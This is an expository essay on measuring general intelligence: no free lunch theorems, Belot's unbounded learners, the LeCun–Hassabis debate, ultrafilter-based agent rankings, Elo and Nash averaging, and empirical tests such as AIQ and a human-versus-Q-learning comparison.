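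- Needle functions are simple but hard to search. Looking at a point with a 0 gives no clue to where the 1 is, so if every position is equally likely, any method needs to look at about half the points on average. Under the universal distribution, the needle functions together always have at least some fixed share of the weight. This limits every search method, including those that no computer could run.

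Suppose this fixed share is 1%. With a million points, every method then needs at least about 5,000 looks on average. Random search needs at most about 500,000 for any function that has a highest value to find, so the best method could be up to 100 times as fast as random search, but no faster, however many points there are.

Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating these limits. If a method's program is 100 bits long, the first argument guarantees a growth rate of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ looks per point, which is too small to matter in practice. The true share of the needle functions may also be tiny. So the theorems allow large differences between methods without showing that any exist.

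Needle functions also show why simplicity is less helpful for acting than for predicting. A predictor that always predicts 0 makes only one mistake on a needle function, but a searcher has to find the one input where the value isn't 0, and knowing that the function has a short program doesn't reveal where that input is.

### Is the even average absurd?

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption behind the even average "misguided". They argue that if every raven so far has been black, it is absurd to think the next one is equally likely to be black, white or red. The world is full of structure, and any learner has to exploit it. As evidence that general learning is possible, they cite Solomonoff induction, which assumes that there is some structure without specifying what kind.

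Wolpert answers that an argument from short programs chooses a prior and then finds that some methods suit it better than others, which is consistent with his theorems. His logic is correct, but Rathmanner and Hutter are also right that this prior describes the world much better than an even average over all functions, which gives nearly all its weight to functions with no pattern. They disagree mostly about what counts as an assumption. The assumption Solomonoff induction makes is very weak, at least for prediction.

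The raven example can't resolve the question, because it uses the success of past predictions to support future ones. Rathmanner and Hutter raise the same worry about circularity in discussing another proposal for getting around the theorems. Hume's problem of induction remains, but someone who accepts ordinary scientific reasoning has already accepted enough structure to avoid the tie.

### No program is the best learner

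All the results so far depend on how we weight the problems. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) collects results that need no weights. A learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, its predictions are always right.

No learner can learn every sequence, because for any learner there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. If the learner is a program, this sequence is computable. Each learner also fails on uncountably many sequences. If we start with a finite string of bits and keep adding the bit the learner predicts next, we get a single infinite sequence, and the learner can learn only sequences produced this way. There are countably many finite strings, so it learns only countably many sequences.

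But any learner can be improved. Hilary Putnam made this argument decades earlier and concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". Belot's construction combines the old learner with a stored sequence that it can't learn:

1. The new learner counts its own mistakes.
2. While the count is even, it makes the same predictions as the old learner.
3. While the count is odd, it predicts the next bit of the stored sequence.

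The new learner switches between its two sources of predictions after each mistake. If it never stops making mistakes on a sequence, both sources must keep making wrong predictions, so the sequence is neither the stored one nor one that the old learner can learn. The new learner therefore learns every sequence the old one does, as well as the stored one.

For example, suppose the old learner always predicts 0 and the stored sequence is 010101… On 010101…, the new learner makes one mistake, on the second bit, then follows the stored sequence and makes no more mistakes. On 110000…, it gets the first and fourth bits wrong, then correctly predicts 0 forever. But it gets every bit of 101010… wrong. We could store that sequence too, but the resulting learner would fail on another sequence, and so on without end.

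The new learner is better than the old one, not tied with it, and we can tell this without weighting the sequences. The list of ever-better learners has no top. The order is only partial, though, because some pairs of learners can't be ranked this way. Every learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction, and no sequence is learnable by both.

Over all computable environments, the cautious rule ranked no policy above any other. Learners are easier to rank because early mistakes don't count against them here, and a wrong prediction never changes what comes next. An agent, however, may be unable to recover from a wrong action.

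The result means there is no best mind if minds are programs and being better means learning more sequences. It doesn't rule out a best learner that isn't a program. Belot's construction also works with an infinite list of stored sequences, and if the learner doesn't have to be a program, the list can contain every computable sequence. That learner learns all of them, so no other learner can learn more computable sequences. But no program can produce that list, so no computer can run this learner.

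The improvements also don't look much like gains in intelligence. Adding 010101… to a learner's memory is more like adding a row to a lookup table than making it cleverer. Belot's standard ignores how many mistakes a learner makes and how long it takes, so it would rank a learner that needs a billion years above a quick one that misses a single sequence. There is still no best learner under one of his more lenient standards, which lets a learner keep making mistakes as long as its error rate shrinks towards zero.

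### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which computers play better than people because people lack the memory to explore enough moves.

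Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no free lunch theorems, any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he said that a general system can in principle learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that human brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. He added that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, so it is more remarkable that they invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

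Putnam's argument contradicts Hassabis's claim if the claim is taken literally. Every program that learns from data fails to learn some computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. A universal machine can run a program that predicts that sequence, but this doesn't mean it can find the program from the data. The claim would be true if the data could include the right program, as when a teacher explains the rule. The failures in the proof are also contrived, because each sequence is designed to defeat one particular learner. Hassabis could therefore drop the word "anything" from his claim and keep most of what he meant.

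The theorems also give little support to LeCun's chess example. It shows that people are worse than machines at one task, for reasons to do with memory. A mind could be worse at every task than a specialist in that task and still be able to do far more tasks than any specialist.

The two men still disagreed in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible within five years, while LeCun said that current AI isn't intelligent.

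### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun develops his side of the argument with Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains could compute anything in principle, limits on memory, time and attention leave people able to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

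Humans can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible functions, but the same is true of every finite mind. Almost all functions have no pattern, so the only way to know their values is to store them one by one. If failing to learn these functions makes humans specialised, it makes every possible computer specialised too, and "specialised" no longer distinguishes one mind from another.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use no free lunch to reject definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They argue that a system with finite energy can't be good at infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each task would approach zero. This argument is separate from the theorem, which doesn't involve energy. It also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but one short procedure for long multiplication can solve infinitely many problems. They acknowledge elsewhere that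 learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure.

Their list of infeasible definitions includes Legg and Hutter's, but that definition is a scale. It can score agents that aren't good at everything, so it can be useful even if no agent reaches the top.

In place of AGI, they propose **superhuman adaptable intelligence**. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. This avoids calling humans general, and learning speed is certainly worth measuring. But the definition has some of the same difficulties as those it replaces:

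- No free lunch applies to learning speed as well. Averaged evenly over all functions, no method learns faster than another, so someone has to decide which tasks count. The definition limits them to useful ones, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what "useful" means.
- People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. No machine can exceed them at it, so no machine could meet the definition as written.

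They sum up their position by saying that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. Their main evidence that a system designed for one task can do extremely well at it is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But the theorem doesn't imply that specialists must win. Suppose the protein problem is 100 and the laundry problem is 010. The order 1, 2, 3 is quicker than the order 3, 1, 2 on both, and slower only on functions with a 1 at the third point, which may be problems that nobody has. A method can therefore be better than another at everything people care about and worse only at other problems.

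A specialist in laundry could still beat both by looking at point 2 first. But a generalist that can tell the two problems apart could match both specialists by looking at point 1 for proteins and point 2 for laundry. Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably count this as specialisation inside the system, but it still means that a single AI could fold both proteins and laundry. Whether it would do so as well as two separate systems depends on engineering and on how much the tasks have in common.

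### Is AGI relative to a set of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes more carefully that nobody can say whether a system is generally intelligent without specifying a family of tasks, how likely each task is, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Given these, Majumdar counts a system as AGI if it meets nine conditions, including succeeding at most tasks, learning new ones quickly, and getting better at one task through experience of others.

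There is a simple proof that whether a system counts as an AGI depends on the probabilities of the tasks. If a system does better on one task than on another, we can set the pass mark between the two results. The system then passes if the first task is certain and fails if the second is. For example, "always press R" gets full marks if the environment is always *Right* and none if it is always *Switch*. The result is correct and unsurprising, but it is a useful reply to anyone who calls a system general without naming any tasks.

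Majumdar goes further in three places, and his arguments there are weaker:

- **Small changes.** He writes that arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities can remove a system's AGI status. His proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If a system may fail 5% of the time and currently never fails, making 1% of its tasks impossible leaves it with a failure rate of 1%, so it still passes. Only a system that is already at the limit is as fragile as he suggests.
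- **Certification.** He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly decide which systems have AGI. But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run for ever, and his definition gives every system a limited budget. If the budget limits running time and there are finitely many tasks of limited length, a tester could simply run the system on all of them.
- **Timelines.** He calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. Most people who make such predictions have some tasks in mind, such as the mental work that people do. Their predictions may be vague, but vague predictions can still be roughly right or wrong.

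He also argues from no free lunch that every notion of general learning depends on a distribution of tasks. Belot's learners are a counterexample. The learner with a stored sequence is more general than the one without it, however likely each sequence is. But we do need weights to rank every pair of learners or to give each learner a single number.

Similarly, if one system does better than another on every task in a family, it has the higher average whatever probabilities are assigned to the tasks. The choice of probabilities can change which system has the higher average only when each is better at some task. Test results, not theorems about all possible functions, can show how often that happens among real systems and whether ability at one task tends to go with ability at others.

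## Can a ranking be built from head-to-head comparisons?

Every total ranking of agents so far has needed weights. Comparing agents two at a time might avoid them, since we would only need to know which agent in each pair does better in which environments. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) treats these comparisons as an election, with agents as candidates and environments as voters. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. He assumes that agents and environments are deterministic and that an agent's total reward over an endless run is finite, though it can be negative.

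### Three agents that beat one another in a circle

The obvious rule is to rank one agent above another if it does better in most environments. For example, suppose three agents each have a lamp and two buttons, L and R. Lefty always presses L, Righty always presses R, and Changer presses L once and then always R. The table shows how many times each agent lights the lamp in three presses.

| Environment | When the lamp lights | Lefty | Changer | Righty |
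|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On every L | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | On the first press if it is L, and on later presses if they are R | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | On the first press if it is R, and on later presses if they repeat the one before | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Lefty beats Changer in environments 1 and 3, Changer beats Righty in 1 and 2, and Righty beats Lefty in 2 and 3. Every contest ends two votes to one, and the results form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox. Majority voting on pairs doesn't produce an ordering in such a case (Morreau 2025, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*).

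### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, gives an exact statement. There are finitely many voters and at least three candidates, and each voter may rank the candidates in any order. A rule has to turn every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking. No rule can do this and also meet three conditions:

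- **Unanimity.** If every voter ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence.** The overall order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.

Most practical rules break the independence condition. Suppose each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters switch to B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 to 7, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

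Adding up rewards does rank the lamp agents, with Lefty scoring 6 and the other two scoring 5. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only rules that use rankings, and this method uses the size of each reward. The theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's weighted average for the same reason.

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters can rank the candidates in any order, but an environment's votes on different pairs of agents are connected because they all come from the same rewards. Alexander acknowledges that this might allow other solutions, but he conjectures that they would be hard to find.

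### Why one environment is not enough

A dictator in this election would be a single environment that settles every comparison. Alexander proves that no deterministic environment can do this well. For any agent and any such environment, a second agent can earn exactly the same reward by replaying the first agent's actions in that environment and ignoring everything it perceives.

Changer is an example. In *Right*, where pressing R lights the lamp, the repeat-or-change policy starts with L, sees a dark lamp, switches to R and stays there. Changer makes the same presses without looking at the lamp, so behavior in *Right* doesn't distinguish an agent that responds to the lamp from a recording of one. A recording for one deterministic environment needs only a single sequence of actions, whereas Block's lookup table needed a stored reply for every possible conversation.

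### Winning blocs

Arrow's theorem requires a finite number of voters, and there are infinitely many environments. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, some rules meet all three conditions. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, then described what such rules have in common. Each one has a collection of winning blocs, which are groups of voters that get their way whenever they agree. If the rule satisfies unanimity and independence, this collection is an **ultrafilter**, which means that:

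1. The empty group is not a winning bloc.
2. Adding voters to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc.
3. The voters that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
4. If we split the voters into two groups, one of the groups is a winning bloc.

Majority voting breaks the third condition. Environments 1 and 2 are a majority of the three, and so are 1 and 3, but the two pairs share only environment 1, which is not a majority.

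With a finite number of voters, an ultrafilter always has a dictator. If we split a winning bloc in two, one of the parts must win, so repeatedly splitting the winning part eventually leaves a single voter. With infinitely many voters, the splitting can go on forever without reaching a single voter. An ultrafilter is called free if no single voter is a winning bloc, and the rules without a dictator are exactly those whose ultrafilter is free.

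Alexander lists environments and chooses an ultrafilter, which determines which sets of environments count as winning blocs. Agent A ranks above agent B if the environments where A earns more form a winning bloc. For any two agents, the environments divide into those where A does better, those where B does better and those where they tie. Exactly one of these groups is a winning bloc, so A ranks above B, below B or level with B. The ranking is also transitive. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, A beats C in every environment the two blocs share. Those shared environments also form a winning bloc, so A ranks above C. This gives a total order of all deterministic agents, with ties.

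### Can anyone write such a ranking down?

All known proofs that free ultrafilters exist are indirect and rely on something like the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections at once without a rule for making them. Nobody can prove that a free ultrafilter exists from the other standard axioms of set theory alone, so nobody can give an explicit example and prove from those axioms that it is one. Alexander suggests that this partly vindicates scholars who think intelligence can't be defined.

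The obstacle is smaller if we rank only computable agents. There are countably many pairs of them, and Eastaugh proves that much weaker axioms are enough when only countably many blocs matter. We could start with every environment on the list and go through the pairs in order. Each pair divides the remaining environments into three groups, at least one of which is infinite. We keep an infinite group and rank the two agents by their results in it. If more than one group is infinite, we choose by a fixed order of preference. We also cross off the first remaining environment each time, so that every environment is eventually removed.

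This procedure describes a definite ranking, but no program can carry it out, because a program can't always tell whether a group is infinite. In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara gives a concrete rule for countably many voters, but computing its results requires an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. One reason, Eastaugh reports, is that if the possible blocs are all the sets a program can recognise, any rule without a dictator contains enough information to solve the halting problem.

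### How much the choice of ultrafilter matters

In a free ultrafilter, no finite group of voters is a winning bloc. If the list repeats no environment, we could therefore delete every environment with a program shorter than a million bits without changing the ranking. Legg and Hutter's score has the opposite bias, towards environments with short programs.

The choice of ultrafilter affects this ranking as much as the choice of reference machine affects Legg and Hutter's. Suppose the list contains every computable deterministic environment. For any two agents that behave differently somewhere, infinitely many of these environments give more reward to the first agent, and infinitely many give more to the second. Any infinite group of environments is a winning bloc in some free ultrafilter, so either agent can rank higher, depending on which free ultrafilter is chosen. Alexander accepts this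 dependence and suggests that different ultrafilters may measure different kinds of intelligence.

A free ultrafilter can still produce the same ranking as a single environment. Multiplying all the rewards in *Right* by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives infinitely many environments that rank every pair of agents exactly as *Right* does. Some free ultrafilter makes this group a winning bloc, so the resulting ranking is the ranking by *Right*, even though no single environment is a dictator. Ruling this out requires deciding when two environments count as the same, as with minds.

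### Teams, and agents that stop when satisfied

Alexander aims to prove general facts about how the intelligence of related agents compares. Suppose a team of agents A and B acts as A for the rest of the run if its first observation is an even number, and as B if it is odd. He proves, for example, that if A ranks above A′ and B ranks above B′, then the team of A and B ranks above the team of A′ and B′.

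Averages don't guarantee this. Suppose half the weight is on environments with an even first observation and half on those with an odd one.

| Agent | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A′ and B′ (each) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The better agents make the worse team, because each acts only where it is weak.

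More strangely, the ultrafilter ranking always ties a team with one of its members. Either the environments with an even first observation are a winning bloc or the others are, and the team acts exactly like one member throughout that bloc. If A and B swapped roles in the table, the team would score 0.9 everywhere, well above either member's average, but the ranking would still tie it with one of them. Alexander describes his comparisons as "rather monolithic".

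His other theorems are about agents that stop once they have earned enough. He assumes that no single reward is more than 1 and that an agent can always skip a turn for a reward of 0. Suppose B ranks level with a version of itself that stops after earning r points. If A ranks above B, then a version of A that stops after earning r + 1 points also ranks above B, because B earns less than r + 1 in some winning bloc, so A has already earned more than B there by the time it stops.

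If environments never punish agents, stopping can't improve an agent's rank, because it only gives up rewards. If environments can punish agents, stopping might improve an agent's rank. An agent that has earned 2 points might go on to earn 10 more in some environments and lose 5 in others. Whether it ranks above the version that stops at 2 depends on which environments are in the winning bloc. Alexander concludes that comparisons of intelligence should depend on how much risk we are willing to take.

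### Ignoring the size of a win

A lead of 10,000 points counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by arguing that every environment has a counterpart that differs only in having rewards 10,000 times as large, so the size of a lead means little. This is a good objection to adding up raw rewards. It is less convincing against Legg and Hutter, who limit the total reward in every environment to 1, though a reward of 0.1 may still not be worth the same in every environment.

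Ignoring the margin of each win also discards information most people would want. An agent that is slightly better in one winning bloc and useless everywhere else ranks above an agent that is nearly as good in that bloc and excellent elsewhere.

### Mixing agents and environments

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) returns to weighted averages and allows randomness. A mixture of agents picks one of its members at random before the run starts and acts as that member throughout. Its expected reward in any environment is the weighted average of its members' rewards, so its Legg-Hutter intelligence is the weighted average of theirs and can't exceed that of its best member.

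An agent in this theory is only a rule giving the probability of each action after each history, so it cannot store the result of the lottery. Instead, it uses its past actions to work out which member it is probably acting as. An even mixture of Lefty and Righty presses L or R first with equal probability. If it pressed L, it must be acting as Lefty, so it keeps pressing L. In *Switch*, where the lamp lights only when the press changes, this mixture never lights the lamp, and neither do its members. An agent that tossed a coin before every press would light it on about half of its presses after the first.

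Several results follow from this averaging:

- **Randomness adds no peaks.** We can picture each agent as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities, with its intelligence as the height of a surface above that point. An agent that acts at random after some history it can reach is halfway between two slightly different agents, and its height is the average of theirs. It can't be higher than both, so every isolated peak is a deterministic agent.
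- **Some traits can't be rewarded.** If an environment pays every agent with some trait more than every agent without it, then mixing agents that have the trait must give another agent that has it. Lefty and Righty are deterministic but their mixture isn't, so no environment pays all deterministic agents more than all others.
- **Two kinds of symmetry are the same.** An even mixture of an agent and its mirror image, which seeks punishment instead of reward, is its own mirror image. If a measure gives all such agents a score of 0, it must give an agent and its mirror image opposite scores.

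Environments, like agents, can be mixed. One such mixture is the lottery that defines AIXI, where an agent's expected reward matches its Legg-Hutter intelligence. Alexander and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every measure based on weighted averages equals performance in one mixed environment, up to a constant factor. The lemma about single environments still holds, because it covers only deterministic ones. In a mixed environment, a recording of an agent's actions can't stand in for the agent, because the agent would act differently depending on which environment the lottery picked.

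### When agents play each other

Agents can also compete directly, with no separate environment acting as voter. The standard way to rank players is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A lead of 400 points, for example, means odds of 10 to 1.

Elo's predictions are right only if odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A has to beat C at 4 to 1. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts that paper and rock are evenly matched, even though paper always wins. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found a similar cycle among real Go programs: a version of AlphaGo using its value network, another using its policy network, and a program called Zen.

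| Match | Actual win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction | Prediction of extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The extended version gives each player two extra numbers that describe its place in the cycle. It predicts all three winners correctly, but the extra numbers don't put the players in order. Balduzzi and colleagues show that any table of results splits exactly into a part that ratings can explain and a cyclic remainder.

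Ratings can also fail without a cycle, when A usually beats both B and C, and B usually beats C, but not at the odds that Elo requires. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are like this, and calls them transitive but not additive. But it also notes that players have observed cycles in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues propose that cycles are common among middling players and rare among the best and worst. If height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at that level, the game has the shape of a spinning top. Weak and middling players can have many styles that counter one another, but there are few ways to play extremely well or to lose to everybody.

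They first prove that long cycles exist. In many games, two players can make a series of moves while either can still win. They can use these moves to signal identity numbers to each other, then look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly. With n bits of signalling, some set of about 2ⁿ strategies can produce any table of wins and losses, including one that forms a single long cycle.

| Game | Bits each player can signal | Guaranteed length of cycle |
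|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | None from this argument |
| Noughts and crosses | 5.58 | 47 |
| Go | At least 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹ |
| StarCraft, Dota or Quake, ten minutes | At least 36,000 | 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ |

So head-to-head results can't rank all possible Go strategies. But the strategies in the proof are contrived and weak, because they are designed to lose whenever the table specifies a loss.

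To study more ordinary players, Czarnecki and colleagues made about 1,000 agents for each of several games, mostly by running search programs at different strengths. They included some that tried to lose, and for StarCraft II they used agents from an existing training project. All nine real games they examined had the spinning-top shape, but games invented for theory did not. In Blotto, for example, where players divide troops between battlefields, cycling kept increasing with skill.

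A thousand agents is a tiny sample, given that noughts and crosses alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, and how the agents were made could affect the shape. Records of human games provide a separate check. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted three-way cycles in games from two online chess sites and found the same shape. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess, with the most cycling among strategies that won between 40% and 60% of the time. These results are good evidence about games that people enjoy, but people may enjoy those games partly because practice reliably improves their play, so the results don't tell us much about all possible environments.

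### Ratings that allow for cycles and copies

Another weakness of Elo ratings is that adding copies of a player can change everyone's rating. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The three deserve equal ratings. If we enter a second copy of C, B usually beats two of its opponents and A usually loses to two, so a plain average puts B first and A last.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose **Nash averaging** to prevent this. Two imaginary managers each choose a probability for fielding each agent, and each tries to beat the other. In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing their own probabilities. An agent's rating is how well it does on average against agents drawn with those probabilities. With one C, each agent has a probability of 1/3. If a second C is added, the two copies split that 1/3 and get 1/6 each, and all the ratings stay equal.

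The method also works for agents and tasks, with one manager choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks hardest for them. When it was applied to results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, human players tied with the best programs of 2018. However, every agent that the first manager fields with positive probability automatically ties for first place, so the tie shows that people were good at some games where programs were weak, not that they were equally good overall. Small changes in the results can also make the equilibrium jump from one team to another.

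Czarnecki and colleagues rank groups of agents by repeating the calculation. They put the equilibrium team in the top group, remove it, find the equilibrium of the remaining agents to form the next group, and continue until no agents are left. Each group as a whole does at least as well as any group below it, but agents in the same group may beat one another in a cycle.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also uses voting. It treats tasks as voters, as Alexander does with environments, but there are finitely many tasks, so the result is computable. One of its rules, maximal lotteries, resembles Nash averaging but considers only which agent wins a majority of the votes. If one agent wins a single task by 10 points and another wins seven tasks by 1 point each, Nash averaging ranks the first higher, while a majority vote ranks the second higher. *Deviation Ratings* (2025)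 extends protection against copies to games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, all strategies rank equally, whereas a plain average favours scissors if most players choose something close to paper.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still presents Elo, voting and game-theoretic methods as alternative ways to evaluate general agents, and notes that Elo remains widely used for language models.

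By Arrow's theorem, no rule based on finitely many rankings can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. If Lefty and Changer are the only candidates, the maximal lottery chooses Lefty, who wins two votes to one. If Righty joins, each agent gets a probability of 1/3, so Lefty and Changer tie, although no environment has changed its vote between them. Alexander's ranking never changes in this way, because it already covers every deterministic agent.

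## What happened when real agents were put on one scale?

No computer can calculate an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence, so anyone who wants to rank real agents has to approximate it or use another test. Researchers tried both in 2011. One test put six simple programs in the expected order, and another gave people and a basic learning program almost the same score.

### Random programs as environments

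Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, replaced the ideal measure with a test called the **algorithmic intelligence quotient**, or AIQ. They don't list every environment and work out its weight. Instead, they generate programs at random and use each one as an environment. Every extra bit halves the chance of generating a particular program, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate it. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample:

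AIQ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here N is the number of programs and Rᵢ is the agent's reward from program number i.

The reference machine runs BF, a language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number in a cell, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's actions, and it writes a reward followed by an observation. For example, the program `,..` reads an action, writes it as the reward, then writes it again as the observation. If the five possible actions give rewards of −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, an agent only has to find the one that gives 100 and keep choosing it.

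Several changes made the test practical:

- Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, because they can't always tell whether it will ever finish. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.
- They run each program twice, the second time with all the rewards reversed. An agent that acts at random therefore scores 0 on average, and a program that pays the same whatever the agent does adds nothing to anyone's score.
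- Each run has a fixed number of cycles, and all rewards count equally. Discounting would give the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

They tested six agents. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | By chance |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
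| Q(0) | Learns how much future reward to expect from each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and sampling possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order, but it is only weak evidence for their test. Most of these agents are more elaborate versions of the one before, so almost any reasonable test of learning would rank them similarly.

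The order also depended on the length of the run. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs, while the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness tried to adjust MC-AIXI to do as well in short runs, but failed. The best agent in a run of 1,000 cycles could therefore differ from the best in a run of 100,000, even in the same environments.

BF was the first and only reference machine they tried, which they took as a hopeful sign that the results don't depend on a special choice of machine. They also tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols and reported qualitatively the same results.

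### Repeating the test

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiment with newly generated programs. With the standard five symbols, the agents ranked in the same order as in the original. In the longest runs, the four simpler learners scored about one point lower than in the original, and MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points lower. In the shortest runs, MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher. Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for MC-AIXI.

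But when Vadinský changed the number of symbols, the order of the agents also changed, contrary to the original report. With more actions to choose from, every learner except Freq scored lower, and MC-AIXI's score fell the most. He suggests that the agents' settings may have been too closely adapted to five symbols. Still, the order changed even though these reference machines differ from each other far less than the contrived ones that theorists use to reverse a ranking.

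An agent's settings also affected its score. Vadinský tested 840 versions of MC-AIXI in runs of 100,000 cycles, and they averaged 47.5. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned further averaged 49.5. One group of 16 versions averaged 26.8, and the best group averaged 51.9. MC-AIXI therefore has a single place on the scale only when all its settings are fixed.

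Legg and Veness found that increasing the depth of history MC-AIXI learned from stopped helping beyond 8, but they suspected that their runs of 50,000 cycles were too short to show the benefit of going deeper. Vadinský's runs were twice as long, and the best versions still did slightly better with a depth of 8 than with 16 or 32.

Vadinský (2018) concludes in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* that the test seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings, and that it may be too simple because the differences between agents are small. The scores are also hard to interpret on their own because the highest achievable score is unknown. It is below 100, since some programs ignore what the agent does, but a score of 50 might be close to the maximum or far below it.

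More modern agents haven't scored much higher. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared two agents that use neural networks with Q-learning, the method behind Q(0). All of them reached similar maximum scores with enough training, though their scores differed greatly after short training. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extended the work to a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

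### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues wanted a test that people and machines could both take. They gave the same seven exercises to a Q-learning program and to each of 20 students and staff from a university department.

Each exercise has three to nine cells, which people see as coloured squares, and a choice of moves between them. Two other agents, Good and Evil, repeat a fixed sequence of moves. The player earns a positive reward for being where Good is and a negative one for being where Evil is, but has to work out which is which because their symbols have no obvious meaning. Exercises last 20 to 80 moves, and all seven take about 20 minutes in total. Scores range from −1 to 1, and random play earns 0 on average.

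| | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |

The difference was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 in the program's favour to about 0.05 in the people's favour, so a large human advantage on these exercises is unlikely. The program and the people both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, and the correlation between complexity and score was stronger for the program (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

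Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the test. They didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they reasoned that the test could not be measuring intelligence in general if it rated the program as highly as a person. They also pointed out that the comparison had favoured the program in some ways, for example because they had tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar exercises and kept the best.

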